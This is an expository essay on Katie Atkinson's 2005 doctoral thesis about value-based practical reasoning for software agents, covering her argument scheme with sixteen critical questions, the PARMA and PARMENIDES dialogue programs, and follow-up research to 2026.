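# Katie Atkinson's doctoral thesis "What Should We Do?" on persuasive argument in practical reasoning

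## The problem the thesis set out to solve

Katie Atkinson's *What Should We Do?* is a doctoral thesis in computer science about arguments over what to do, and about how to build software that can take part in them. Atkinson submitted it to the University of Liverpool in September 2005. Trevor Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney supervised it. Paul Leng, also at Liverpool, and Douglas Walton, a philosopher at the University of Winnipeg, examined it. The thesis extends Walton's account of practical argument.

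The software in question is the autonomous agent: a program that acts in some environment, without step-by-step instruction, to meet the objectives its designers gave it. Such agents often need information or help from one another, so they have to deal with one another's proposals. Atkinson asks by what means they can "make, question, defend and jointly reason about proposals for action". She set herself four goals:

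1. To give a theory of persuasion about action in which every conclusion stays open to challenge.
2. To separate matters of fact from matters of preference within that theory, and so explain how rational parties can disagree about what to do.
3. To turn the theory into something an agent can compute with, so that it can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart and respond to each appropriately.
4. To work through examples in several domains (she chose politics, medicine and law), showing that the account models human practical reasoning better than decision theory does.

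### The 2.30 to London

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, as opposed to reasoning about what is the case. Aristotle gave it the form of a syllogism, with premises that lead to a conclusion, and most later writers have started from some version of his. Atkinson takes her working example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> I have to be in London by 4.15.
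> The 2.30 train will get me there by 4.15.
> So I'll catch the 2.30.

A sensible person can accept both premises of this argument and still decide not to catch the train. There may be another way to reach London in time, such as a lift from a friend. Catching the train may rule out something the traveller wants more than being in London. Or the journey may have another consequence, like a ruinous fare, that makes the trip not worth taking. Anyone who accepts the premises of a valid deduction has to accept its conclusion, but the train argument works backwards from a goal to one way of achieving it, and there might be others.

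Atkinson is not satisfied with the obvious repair, which is to write the missing considerations into the premises: all things considered, I want to be in London, and the best way of getting there, all things considered, is the 2.30. The philosopher John Searle tried a version of this and was not satisfied with it either. Nobody with limited time and imperfect information can consider all things, and "best" has no agreed meaning here. Much of the purpose of the reasoning is to find out what we think is best.

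The repair fails because evidence can compel a rational agent to believe something, but nothing comparable compels it to adopt a goal. Atkinson and her co-authors later described this as a difference of direction. When agents reason about facts, they fit their beliefs to the one world they share. When they reason about action, they look for ways to fit the world to their desires, which differ from one agent to another.

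### How agents of the time made up their minds

By 2005 the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model was one of the most influential agent designs. It goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who added intentions to the older pairing of beliefs and desires. Intentions are the states of affairs an agent has committed itself to bringing about. Atkinson uses the Procedural Reasoning System as her example, a popular implementation that draws its plans from a prewritten library.

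Atkinson follows the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge in dividing an agent's deliberation into two phases. The agent first generates options by working out which goals it could pursue, given its current beliefs and intentions, and searching the plan library for plans whose preconditions hold. It then filters the options, typically with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The agent adds the chosen option to its intentions.

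To a limited extent, this design answers all three objections to the train syllogism. The agent can consider every alternative because the library is finite, and it can compare goals because the utility function ranks them. It need not check for side effects, since the designer should have put only acceptable plans in the library. Atkinson grants that this works for some systems, but objects that the designer has done the practical reasoning beforehand and the agent only looks up the result. The agent cannot take into account an option nobody foresaw or a new reason to rank things differently. She expects this problem to get worse when agents belong to a group with its own objectives and values.

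John Pollock's OSCAR was a more elaborate agent. It could withdraw a conclusion when new information undermined it, and it had "likings" as well as beliefs, desires and intentions, but it still chose between plans by their expected utility. Atkinson reports the philosopher David Hitchcock's criticism that OSCAR could not exchange arguments with other agents, did not consider their likings, and could not belong to a group that makes decisions together.

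### What a utility function does well

Judging utility functions only by agents built with a fixed one would be unfair. The simplest utility function records how someone ranks their options. A richer kind also measures how strongly they prefer one option to another, which makes it possible to weigh risks.

A holiday example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to measure utility. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility is then the chance of Cardiff that would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive to you as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility, the average utility of its prizes weighted by their probabilities, is (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 ×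 0) = 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if your preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, a utility function exists on which you always prefer the option with the higher expected utility.

Giving up the numbers has a drawback. John Fox and Simon Parsons had proposed several less numerical ways of evaluating actions, one of which marks states with a plus or a minus. Atkinson points out in her survey that an agent facing two pluses then needs some further way to choose between them.

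Searle's best-known objection concerns the axiom of continuity. He reasoned that because he values both his life and 25 pence, the axioms imply that there are odds at which he would bet his life against 25 pence. If death has utility 0, life with an extra 25 pence has utility 1, and life as it is has utility *b*, slightly below 1, then a bet that pays off with probability *p* and otherwise kills him has an expected utility of *p*. He should therefore take the bet whenever *p* is greater than *b*, and there is always some probability between *b* and 1, however close *b* is to 1. Searle concluded that no odds would induce him to take the bet, and that even if some did, he would not stake his child's life on the same terms. Several decision theorists told him that this was plainly irrational.

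They have a case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, people who recoil from such a bet would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny chance of death for a small gain. Gustafsson (2022) defends each of the axioms, including continuity, with "money pump" arguments. In the standard example, a person with circular preferences accepts a series of trades that each look good to them, and ends up with what they started with and less money.

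However, the street-crossing reply does not settle the matter. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson observes that our taking such risks does not show that it would be irrational to refuse them, and that we may not even think of the danger as we step off the kerb. He also works out what a refusal like Searle's commits a person to. Suppose the possible outcomes are ranked in small steps from worst to best, and someone will give up a sure outcome for a good enough chance of the next one up, at the risk of the next one down. If they will also always let the possible loss get one step worse in return for a high enough chance of winning, then repeating this second trade eventually leads them to risk the worst outcome for the smallest available gain. To refuse that gamble, they need a threshold, possibly a blurry one, beyond which they stop making these trades. This position is consistent,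 so "plain irrational" seems too strong. But an exception for catastrophes is a weak reason to drop utility functions from a software agent in general, and Atkinson's case depends more on two other things she found in Searle.

### Disagreement without error

Searle claims that preferences are usually a product of practical reasoning, not an input to it. Suppose I want to go to London, and so I want a plane ticket. I am also afraid of flying and want to avoid frightening myself, so I want not to fly. Both chains of reasoning are sound and the desires they start from are compatible, yet the desires they lead to conflict. If I believe *p* and believe that *p* implies *q*, I am committed to believing *q*, but if I *want* *p* and believe that *p* implies *q*, I need not want *q*. A doctor who prescribes a painful treatment, for example, intends the cure and not the pain, and has not failed if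 the patient feels none. For Searle, then, practical reasoning consists largely in settling conflicts between desires, so a ranking of preferences fixed beforehand assumes what the reasoning has to produce.

This objection is weaker against decision theory itself than it looks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern construct utilities from the preferences a person already has, however the person arrived at them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers also deny that rationality requires a person to have a preference between every pair of options. The objection does apply to an agent whose designer built in its ranking before it faced any situation, and Atkinson wants to improve on that kind of agent.

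Atkinson also takes from Searle the idea that people who share the same standards of rationality and have all the information may still rationally disagree, because they have different values and interests, each of which may be rationally acceptable. Neither idea she takes from him seems to depend on the most disputed claim in *Rationality in Action*, that a "gap" in causation separates our reasons from our decisions and that we experience this gap when we choose. In a review of the book, Curran Douglass doubted that anyone could experience an absence of sufficient causes. Douglass also noted that Searle, in his introduction, calls the model of rationality he attacks "a pretty good model".

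Searle explains why disagreement persists, but Atkinson also needed an account of how people argue in spite of it. She took one from Chaim Perelman, a philosopher of law and rhetoric. Perelman held that when people oppose each other over a decision, neither side has necessarily made a mistake in logic or calculation. They may differ about which rule applies, how to interpret the facts, or how much weight to give the values involved. In court, each party appeals to different values, and the judge is guided by those the legislature meant to protect. Whether an argument succeeds therefore depends on its *audience*, the person or group it addresses, who have their own ranking of values. It can persuade one audience but not another even when both agree on every fact. Floriana Grasso and her colleagues had already used the idea in Daphne, a program that argues with people about healthy eating,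 to explain why some people are harder to persuade.

In Atkinson's thesis, a "value" is a social interest or attitude, such as respect for life, that explains why a goal is worth pursuing. It is not a number. An agent told only that an outcome has a utility of 0.8 has little to dispute, but if the reason given is that the action protects life, the agent can deny that it would or answer that something else matters more in this case.

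### Walton's scheme

Atkinson still needed a form for arguments that can be good without being conclusive. She considered the layout that Stephen Toulmin proposed in 1958, which adds elements to the usual premises and conclusion, such as a warrant that justifies the step between them and a rebuttal that would defeat the claim. She found it too coarse for her purpose because it treats arguments about action and arguments about belief alike, has no separate place for values, and gives an opponent little guidance on the different ways to attack.

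Walton's method suited her better. His argument schemes are templates for common kinds of argument, and the conclusion of such an argument stands only until someone successfully challenges it. Each scheme comes with a standard set of critical questions that test the ways an argument of that kind can fail. If an opponent raises one and the proponent has no satisfactory answer, the presumption in favour of the conclusion lapses.

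For practical reasoning Walton gave two schemes in 1996, one for actions that are necessary to a goal and one for actions that are sufficient. Walton, in *Goal-Based Reasoning for Argumentation*, illustrates the difference: paying tuition is necessary for graduating but won't get anyone a degree by itself, while swatting a mosquito is sufficient to kill it, though it could have died some other way. Atkinson builds on the sufficient-condition scheme, which in slightly simplified wording is:

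> Agent *a* has goal G.
> Doing action A is enough for *a* to achieve G.
> Therefore *a* ought to do A.

Four critical questions go with it:

1. Could *a* achieve G in some other way?
2. Is it possible to do A?
3. Does *a* have other goals that should count?
4. Would A have other consequences that should count?

Apart from the question about possibility (the 2.30 may not be running), these critical questions repeat the objections to the train syllogism. The objections defeated the syllogism as a proof, but in a conversation they are ordinary questions that the proponent can often answer. No one has to consider everything in advance, because the discussion can reopen whenever somebody thinks of something new. Unlike the utility function, however, the scheme does not settle which of two proposals to act on when both survive questioning. For that, Atkinson uses value-based argumentation frameworks,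 Bench-Capon's method for working out which arguments a given audience should accept. Each argument in such a framework is linked to a value, and an attack on it fails if the audience prefers its value to the attacker's.

Walton's scheme also cannot represent the kind of disagreement that Searle and Perelman described. It includes the goal G but no reason for wanting it, so two agents who agree about the facts but hold different values have no critical question that would reveal the difference. In *Evaluating practical reasoning*, Walton himself later replaced his original 1990 scheme with a purely instrumental one and a more complex one that includes values. Atkinson and her supervisors had been publishing their own extension of his 1996 version since 2003, first in a paper on persuasion in law and then in a 2004 workshop paper, *Justifying Practical Reasoning*. In the thesis, she separates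 the circumstances, the goal and the value that the goal promotes, and expands the four critical questions to sixteen.

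## The argument scheme, its sixteen critical questions and the dialogue programs

Atkinson took Walton's "goal" apart because the word can cover several different things. Her example is another train journey. A traveller in Liverpool has a friend in London, 200 miles away, who is about to go to Australia indefinitely. To catch him, the traveller has to reach London before 4.30, and the 1.30 train arrives at 4.15. The traveller could justify taking it in any of these ways:

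- I want to be in London before 4.30.
- I want to see my friend before he leaves.
- Friendship requires me to see him before he leaves.

Taking the train is the proposed action each time, but the answer to Walton's question about other ways to achieve the goal depends on the reason for the trip. A traveller who only wants to be in London on time could drive there. One who wants to see the friend could say goodbye at Heathrow Airport instead of going into the city. If friendship is what matters, a telephone call with an apology might be enough.

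Atkinson therefore distinguishes the state an action brings about, the part of that state the agent wants (the goal), and the value behind the goal. Separating the state from the goal allows for side effects, such as the traveller also arriving with less money. She treats values as distinct from goals, rather than as bigger goals, because one state can promote several values and many states can promote the same value. An agent that knows the value behind its goal can look for another way to promote that value.

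Atkinson concedes that the distinction between goals and values depends on context. Good health may be the value behind curing a patient, but in a wider discussion it may be a goal, pursued for the sake of longevity. She also expects the designer to supply the values that agents recognise, although each agent can subscribe to its own selection. The designer therefore still does in advance some of the work she wanted agents to do for themselves.

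### The scheme and its questions

Atkinson calls her scheme AS1. In slightly simplified wording, it is:

> In circumstances R
> we should do action A,
> which will bring about circumstances S,
> which achieve goal G,
> which promotes value V.

For the traveller, R is being in Liverpool while the friend is still in London, A is catching the 1.30, S is being in London at 4.15, G is seeing the friend, and V is friendship.

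Greenwood (Atkinson's maiden name), Bench-Capon and McBurney set out the scheme with fifteen ways to attack it in *Towards a Computational Account of Persuasion in Law* (2003). They gave a second version for past actions, with "was rightly performed" in place of "should", but treated the two as formally equivalent. In 2004, Atkinson and colleagues connected these attacks to Walton's four critical questions. They split his question about alternatives into three, one each for the consequences, the goal and the value. They split his questions about other goals and other consequences into two each and kept his question about whether the action is possible, giving eight questions. The other eight test things Walton had taken for granted, such as whether the agent is right about its circumstances and whether the goal promotes the value.

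There were still only fifteen attacks for sixteen questions, because one attack covered both impossible circumstances and impossible consequences. Atkinson split that attack in two in the thesis, so that each question has an attack with the same number. The table lists shortened versions of the questions and the kind of dispute she thinks each one raises.

| No. | Critical question | What the dispute is about |
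|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are the circumstances as the proponent believes? | What is true |
| 2 | If so, would the action have the consequences claimed? | What is true |
| 3 | Would those consequences bring about the goal? | Representation |
| 4 | Does the goal promote the value? | What is true |
| 5 | Could another action have the same consequences? | What is best |
| 6 | Could the agent achieve the goal another way? | What is best |
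| 7 | Could the agent promote the value another way? | What is best |
| 8 | Does the action have a side effect that demotes the value? | What is best |
| 9 | Does it have a side effect that demotes another value? | What is best |
| 10 | Does the action promote another value? | What is best |
| 11 | Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? | What is best |
| 12 | Are the circumstances, as described, possible? | Representation |
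| 13 | Is the action possible? | What is true |
| 14 | Are the consequences, as described, possible? | Representation |
| 15 | Is the goal achievable? | Representation |
| 16 | Is the value a legitimate one? | Representation |

The last column lists what the parties can do next. If they disagree about what is true, they can agree on a way to investigate, or ask someone whose word they both accept. Disputes about representation concern the language and logic of the argument, as when one party uses a concept that the other does not have. Software agents can avoid most of these disputes by agreeing on an ontology, a shared vocabulary of concepts, before they start.

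Disputes about what is best depend on preferences, and Atkinson wants the parties to settle everything else first. Sometimes one party has the authority to decide. In government, she suggests, advisers establish the facts and ministers choose between actions according to their own values. Where nobody has that authority, the parties can negotiate, vote or agree to disagree. Following Searle, she does not count agreeing to disagree as a failure.

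Her classification is least convincing for question 16, which covers the objection that a value is not worth promoting. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney list this objection as a dispute about representation in their 2004 technical report, *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*. Yet they also write that the parties must agree on an order of preference among values to settle it, which makes it a dispute about what is best. The thesis keeps it under representation. But someone who denies that national prestige is worth a war understands what national prestige means, so a shared vocabulary would not end the disagreement.

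### The formal version

To state the attacks exactly, Atkinson assumes five finite sets:

- *Acts* contains the possible actions. They can be as large as declaring war.
- *Props* contains propositions, such as "the traveller is in London".
- *States* contains descriptions of the world, each of which marks every proposition as true or false.
- *Goals* contains formulas built from the propositions.
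- *Values* contains the values.

The relation apply(A, R, S) holds when doing A in state R results in state S. The function *value* takes a goal and returns a value with a sign, so value(G) = ⟨v, +⟩ means that G promotes v. A minus sign means that G demotes v, and "=" is neutral.

An argument in the form of AS1 is then sound only if four statements hold:

1. R is the case.
2. apply(A, R, S).
3. S ⊨ G, which means that G is true in state S.
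4. value(G) = ⟨v, +⟩.

None of these contains the word "should", which classical logic does not readily express. Greenwood and colleagues say that the four statements give a reason for doing A and establish a *prima facie* case for it, but that "A should be done" is a stronger claim.

Attacks 1 to 4 each deny one of the statements, with varying force. Against statement 2, the opponent might only say that the 1.30 will not reach London by 4.15. A stronger attack adds that it will arrive at 5.00, and a still stronger one adds that the traveller will therefore miss the friend. The opponent can also add that the real outcome would fail to promote friendship, would damage it, or would promote or damage some other value. Atkinson counts seven variants of this attack. Greenwood and colleagues point out that an opponent who offers a rival account of what will happen may have to defend it, whereas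 one who merely denies the original account may not.

The more interesting attacks don't dispute any of the four statements. In attack 9, the opponent accepts that A leads from R to S and that S achieves G, but points to another formula H that is also true in S, with value(H) = ⟨w, −⟩, where w is a different value from v. Suppose the fare would use up the traveller's rent money. The train will still arrive on time and the traveller will still see the friend, but H, "the traveller cannot pay the rent", demotes financial security. H is a "goal" only in the technical sense that it is a formula with a bearing on some value, whether or not anyone wants it.

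Attack 6 consists of proposing a different action B, where apply(B, R, T) holds and G is also true in T. Driving to Heathrow is such an action. It leads to a different state than taking the train would, but the traveller sees the friend in both states.

Attack 11 has three variants, which differ in how much the conflict between two plans rules out. Suppose the traveller's daughter is in a school play in Liverpool that afternoon, and going to it would promote the value of family. In the mildest variant, the opponent argues that the traveller cannot both catch the train and carry out a particular plan for getting to the play, though another plan might work. In the next, the claim is that the traveller cannot be in London at 4.15 and also be at the play, however they try to get there. In the strongest, the claim is that being in London is incompatible with every goal that would promote family,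 which seems false here because the traveller could take the daughter out at the weekend.

The variants in Atkinson's table total 34, and 19 of them belong to the first four attacks. The total was already 34 when there were fifteen attacks, because she only regrouped the variants by splitting the attack on impossible states and moving one variant of attack 10 to attack 7. Atkinson allows a goal to promote several values, but in the formal version the function *value* gives each goal only one.

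Attack 10 is odd because the opponent agrees that the proponent should do A. The opponent also agrees that A would promote v, but argues that it would promote w as well, and that w may be the better reason for doing it. The choice of reason makes little difference to someone deciding whether to catch a train. Atkinson and colleagues explain that it matters when people use a past action as a precedent, because the reason for the old decision determines which new cases the precedent covers.

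The 2003 law paper gives an example from trade secret disputes. In *Televation*, the plaintiff had taken security measures and won, and a new plaintiff cites the case to argue that a company which took such measures should win. The defendant can accept that the court decided *Televation* correctly but argue that a different feature of the case justified the decision, since the plaintiff in *Motorola v Fairchild* had also taken security measures and lost. If the defendant is right, *Televation* may not help the new plaintiff.

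### PARMA

People seldom state all five elements of AS1 when they argue. Atkinson and colleagues give the example "We should invade Iraq to depose Saddam", which leaves out the present circumstances and any reason for wanting Saddam gone. Leaving these out can help the speaker, because listeners may supply their own reasons and agree to the invasion without agreeing why. It also makes the argument hard to criticise. An opponent who answers that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction may be attacking a goal the speaker never had. A program for such debates therefore has to let people ask for the missing elements as well as attack the stated ones.

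PARMA (Persuasive ARgument for Multiple Agents) is a set of rules for dialogues in which participants try to persuade each other about what to do. It permits 25 moves, in five groups of five. Participants use one group to manage the dialogue itself, for instance by entering it, ending a turn or rejecting a denial. They use the other four to ask about an element of the other side's position, state an element of their own, deny an element, or deny that an element exists at all.

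Attacks are combinations of these moves. To make attack 9, a player states the consequences of the action, states that H is true in them, and states that H demotes w.

Each player has a commitment store, a public record of their commitments during the dialogue. Atkinson takes the idea from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, for whom a commitment is a statement that the speaker must defend if someone attacks it, even if they don't believe it. The stores determine which moves are legal. A player must commit to a description of the circumstances before proposing an action, and can deny a claim about consequences only if the other player has made it. Atkinson gives such conditions for 24 of the 25 moves, all except "deny action", which none of her attacks uses.

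Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney published the rules in 2004 in *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Multi-Agent Argument over Proposals for Action*, which also outlines a more abstract semantics. The semantics uses category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with objects and the arrows between them. It treats states as objects and actions as arrows from one state to another, so a player who attacks a proposal is denying that some object, arrow or mapping exists.

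Atkinson also wrote a Java program that referees a dialogue between two people. It checks each move against the rules, rejects illegal ones, and displays the commitment stores so that the players can see where they agree and what they could attack. In her sample dialogue, two people are planning a holiday. The first wants to go to a Greek island and the second wants to ski. The first objects that skiing is expensive (attack 9), and the second replies that resorts in Eastern Europe are cheap (attack 7). The first accepts this and agrees to go skiing.

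The program was meant as a proof of concept, and Atkinson is frank about its weaknesses. She draws three lessons from it:

1. A referee cannot see what the players believe and has to go by their moves. The conditions for making a move legally may therefore differ from the conditions for making it sincerely.
2. Natural dialogue is so flexible that the rules may constrain the players too little for the computer to be of much help.
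3. The players need some goodwill. An uncooperative player can stay within the rules and still bring the discussion to a standstill.

A more basic difficulty for casual users was that they had to know the theory well enough to recognise which combination of moves would express their objection. Choosing the moves was almost as hard as putting the objection into good English. In the workshop paper, Atkinson and colleagues conclude that playing the game was no easier than arguing aloud, so it did not improve the quality of the argument.

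The program also recorded a disagreement and ended the dialogue if a player rejected a denial, even when the dispute was about a fact the players could have looked up. Atkinson notes that a system with other kinds of dialogue could have moved on to a search for information.

### PARMENIDES

An alternative to free dialogue was already implicit in a 2003 paper about letters to government ministers, *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, by Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney. It considers how a government might defend paying for lone parents' child care so that they can take jobs. The government might claim that lone parents want to work, and that working would give them job satisfaction and increase national output. It might instead claim that a lack of child care keeps them poor, or that it cannot afford to support all of them adequately but can afford the child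 care. Evidence that many lone parents would rather look after their own children counts against the claim that they want to work, but not against the claim about what the government can afford. If a minister writes in ordinary prose, a reader may not be able to tell which case the minister is making.

Greenwood and colleagues also recalled research from the late 1980s on benefit claim forms. People filling in paper forms ignored the notes and lost their way. An electronic form that controlled the order of the questions and showed information only when it was relevant was easier to complete and produced more accurate answers.

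PARMENIDES (Persuasive ARguMENt In DEmocracieS) treats political argument in much the same way. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney described the first version in *PARMENIDES* in 2004. The website presents a government's case for an action and leads visitors through a fixed series of forms, so they can attack the case by ticking boxes without knowing anything about the theory. The example is the case for invading Iraq as it stood in 2003, before the invasion.

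The visitor first reads the whole argument, set out according to AS1 with the consequences and the goal merged for simplicity. Anyone who accepts it can leave at once. The others go through the following questions:

1. Do you share the values behind the argument? (attack 16)
2. Would the intended consequences promote those values, and would the action have any consequences that compromise them? (attacks 4 and 8)
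3. Would the action have the consequences claimed? (attack 2)
4. Could another action achieve them? (attack 5)
5. Is the description of the present situation correct? (attack 1)

That covers six of the sixteen attacks. Atkinson omits those that question whether the argument is well formed, since she relies on the government to present a coherent case, and attack 10, because it does not dispute the action. The remaining four, attacks 6, 7, 9 and 11, involve a counter-proposal, and the thesis handles them with a second series of forms that the 2004 version lacked. Visitors enter up to six circumstances, an action, up to six consequences and up to six reasons why those consequences are desirable. The program then assembles the answers into a new argument.

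The fixed order has drawbacks. In Atkinson's theory, people should agree on the circumstances before they argue about what an action would do, but in PARMENIDES the questions about the circumstances come last. A visitor who thinks Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction therefore has to say whether an invasion would remove them before being able to dispute that they exist. Atkinson added a "not applicable" box for this reason. The program sends visitors who reject all the government's values straight to the exit, on the grounds that further debate would be fruitless, so it doesn't record what they think of the facts. Leaving attack 9 to the second series is also surprising, because someone who objects mainly that an invasion would breach international law has to recast the objection as a case for doing something else.

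The answers go into a database in a form that can be counted. A government could distinguish people who support an invasion to change the regime from those who support it for international security. Among opponents, it could distinguish those who think Saddam has no weapons, those who think he would never use them, and those who think he would disarm without a war. It would then know which part of its case to strengthen. A moderator reads what visitors write in their own words, and can add a circumstance to the government's list if enough people raise it.

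Atkinson is satisfied that the intended audience can use PARMENIDES, as she and her colleagues had already judged in 2004. Neither account supports this with a trial on members of the public, so it remained untested whether ordinary visitors would find the questions clear or feel that the forms had captured their objections. The evaluation chapter of the thesis compares the program only with a version of the same debate for software agents. The design does remove the main obstacle in the Java program, which was the need to understand the theory. Atkinson also suggested creating agents to represent the views in the database and debate the question with each other.

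## Research built on the thesis, 2006 to 2026

In the formal part of the thesis, a single agent's action leads from one state to another. That is enough for a traveller choosing a train, but in many problems the result of an agent's action depends on what other agents do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon addressed this limitation in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (2007), where they also admitted that their way of generating arguments from the scheme had been rather ad hoc. To deal with both problems, they restated the scheme in terms of a formal model from which a program could produce the arguments.

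### Actions that depend on other agents

The model is an action-based alternating transition system (AATS), which Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek had introduced in 2005. It is a map of states connected by *joint actions*. A joint action consists of one action by every agent, all performed at once, whether or not the agents are cooperating. An AATS has these parts:

- a finite set Q of states, including an initial state q₀
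- a set of agents, each with its own set of actions
- a function ρ, which gives the states in which an agent can perform a given action
- a function τ, where τ(q, j) is the state that results from joint action j in state q
- a set of propositions, and a function π that lists the ones true in each state

Atkinson and Bench-Capon added a set of values and a function δ that labels each move between states with the signs the thesis had given to goals, so δ(q, r, v) is "+" if going from q to r promotes value v. With p as the goal, the scheme becomes:

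> The initial state is q.
> Agent i should do α, as its part in joint action j,
> because τ(q, j) = r,
> p is true in r but not in q,
> and δ(q, r, v) is +.

Agent i controls only its own action, α, so the other agents can produce a joint action other than j by acting differently. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore added a seventeenth critical question, about whether the other agents will do their part. An opponent raises it by pointing to a joint action k in which i still does α but the outcome is different.

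They also sorted the questions into three stages. The agents first formulate the problem by building the model, which questions 2 to 4 and 12 to 16 challenge. Next they settle the facts about which state they are in (question 1) and what the others will do (question 17). Last, they choose an action, using questions 5 to 11. Two agents who agree on the model and the facts will generate the same arguments and can differ only in how they rank the values.

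This is neater than the classification in the thesis, but it has a drawback. The thesis treated whether an action would have the claimed consequences as a factual dispute. Here the agents must settle that while building the model, before they start arguing about what to do. Question 3, whether the consequences achieve the goal, is no longer distinct from question 2, because a goal is now just one of the basic propositions.

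*Value-based Argumentation*, a 2020 survey by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, illustrates the model with a river-crossing puzzle from their 2007 journal article. A farmer has to get a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. If he leaves them unattended together, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds. He cares most about keeping the chicken and the seeds, then about making progress, and least about having the dog's company.

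If he takes the dog first, the joint action includes the chicken eating the seeds, and if he takes the seeds first, it includes the dog eating the chicken. Taking the chicken promotes progress and demotes nothing, so he takes it across and rows back alone. He could now make progress with either the dog or the seeds, and he picks the dog for its company. He can't leave the dog with the chicken, so he brings the chicken back, takes the seeds over, and returns for the chicken.

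The farmer solves the puzzle without looking more than one move ahead, but only because progress is divided into two kinds. Returning to an earlier state demotes one kind, and carrying a possession back to the first bank demotes the other, which is less important. Without that distinction, he would have no reason to bring the chicken back rather than sit still. Atkinson had objected that the designers of BDI agents did the practical reasoning in advance, and here too some of it was done in advance, when the value labels were chosen.

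### Criticising a policy by program

PARMENIDES could record a visitor's objections but could not raise any of its own. A program with an AATS can. Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, describe one written in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Their example is a government deciding how to reduce road deaths. It can install speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Motorists can slow down or carry on as before, and a third agent called Nature determines whether accidents fall. The model allows six joint actions:

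| Government | Motorists | Accidents | Values promoted | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Carry on | No change | None | None |
| Installs cameras | Carry on | No change | Budget | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | Fall | Life, compliance | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | No change | Compliance | Freedom |
| Educates motorists | Slow down | Fall | Life, compliance | Budget |
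| Educates motorists | Carry on | Fall | Life | Budget |

Wyner and colleagues found that some of the critical questions were ambiguous. Someone who denies that the circumstances are as described may mean that the action is impossible, or only that it would have different effects. Their program treats these as separate objections. Suppose the government argues for cameras because there are too many road deaths, but in the critic's model deaths are acceptable and speeding is widespread. The government can still install cameras in those circumstances, so the program issues a warning. If the critic's view of the circumstances made installing them impossible, the program would raise a fatal objection.

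The two sides can disagree about what an action leads to or which values it promotes, but they must share the same propositions, actions and values. The program also cannot question or justify its own model. In the table, education always reduces accidents, and the model contains no joint action in which education fails to do so. A sceptic about driver education therefore cannot use question 17 to argue that it might fail, and has to dispute the model instead.

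Atkinson and Bench-Capon choose between the arguments by putting them into a value-based argumentation framework, where the audience's ranking of values determines which attacks succeed. Suppose motorists would slow down for cameras and this would save lives. An audience that ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance will accept cameras to save lives and reject education because of its cost. If it expects motorists to keep speeding, it will still accept cameras, but to help the budget. An audience that ranks freedom above life, with budget still first, will do nothing.

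According to the survey, an audience that ranks freedom first, then budget, life and compliance, would choose education. This seems to be a slip, because the cost objection defeats education for any audience that ranks budget above life.

PARMENIDES developed into the Structured Consultation Tool, part of a European project called IMPACT. Users can criticise a government's proposal or enter their own, which the program criticises by applying the questions. Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Artificial Argumentation*, report that researchers had modelled debates about speed cameras and a ban on fox hunting, mainly with PARMENIDES. They mention no trials with the public, and the original version of PARMENIDES had none.

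### Time, goals and actions done for their own sake

Two years after the AATS version, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) listed several of its faults in *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*. It could justify an action only by the state it led to, so it could not justify going for a walk to enjoy the sunshine. Its reasoning extended only one step ahead. It also required the agent to identify exactly which state it was in and which it would reach, which invited objections about irrelevant details.

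Bench-Capon and Atkinson turned for a remedy to Charles Hamblin, whose commitment stores Atkinson had used in PARMA. Hamblin's work on commands gave actions and states equal status, since we can order someone to bring about a result or simply to do something. They added a scheme for actions that promote a value in themselves. They also adapted Walton's scheme for necessary actions, which the thesis had passed over, to justify steps such as booking a ticket for tomorrow's play. They found it too strict to require that the step be necessary now, so they allowed any step that the agent must take at some point before the play. The argument then gives no reason to book today instead of later.

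Atkinson and Bench-Capon returned to both problems in *Taking the Long View* (2014). They added a second function, ε, which labels the joint action itself. For example, if Tom enjoys fishing and Dick doesn't, the pair end up with fish whichever of them fishes, but only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure. They also listed six kinds of reason for taking part in a joint action and six against. Some of these concern what the action makes possible or puts at risk later.

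Their example is a chess player who can force an immediate draw. The player could instead choose a safe line, which wins if the opponent makes a mistake and otherwise still allows the draw, or an adventurous line, which could end in a win or a loss. Looking one move ahead, the player sees that the draw saves time, the adventurous line is exciting, and the safe line just wastes time. Looking further ahead, the player sees that the safe line offers a chance of winning at no risk, while the adventurous line could leave the player regretting the lost draw. The one-step version therefore misses the reason for choosing the safe line.

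The same paper breaks the scheme into a tree of smaller ones. The top scheme has three premises: the circumstances hold, the action is possible, and taking part in the joint action promotes a value. Each premise is the conclusion of another scheme, with its own points of attack. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also made question 17 more demanding. With *n* agents and two actions each there can be 2ⁿ joint actions, so an opponent can nearly always imagine another agent spoiling the plan. The opponent now has to argue that this agent has a reason to spoil it, judged by the agent's own values.

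In 2006, Atkinson and Bench-Capon applied the scheme to moral problems. Such work treated moral considerations as values to be ranked with the rest. By 2014 they saw a drawback: an agent that ranks money above respect for the moral law can set a moral objection aside. They suggested that the objection could instead be an *undercutter*, an attack that succeeds whatever the audience prefers, so the proponent has to defeat it with a further argument. They were unsure whether this would ever be desirable. It would limit people's freedom to rank values differently, an idea the thesis took from Searle and Perelman, and someone would have to decide which moral rules qualify.

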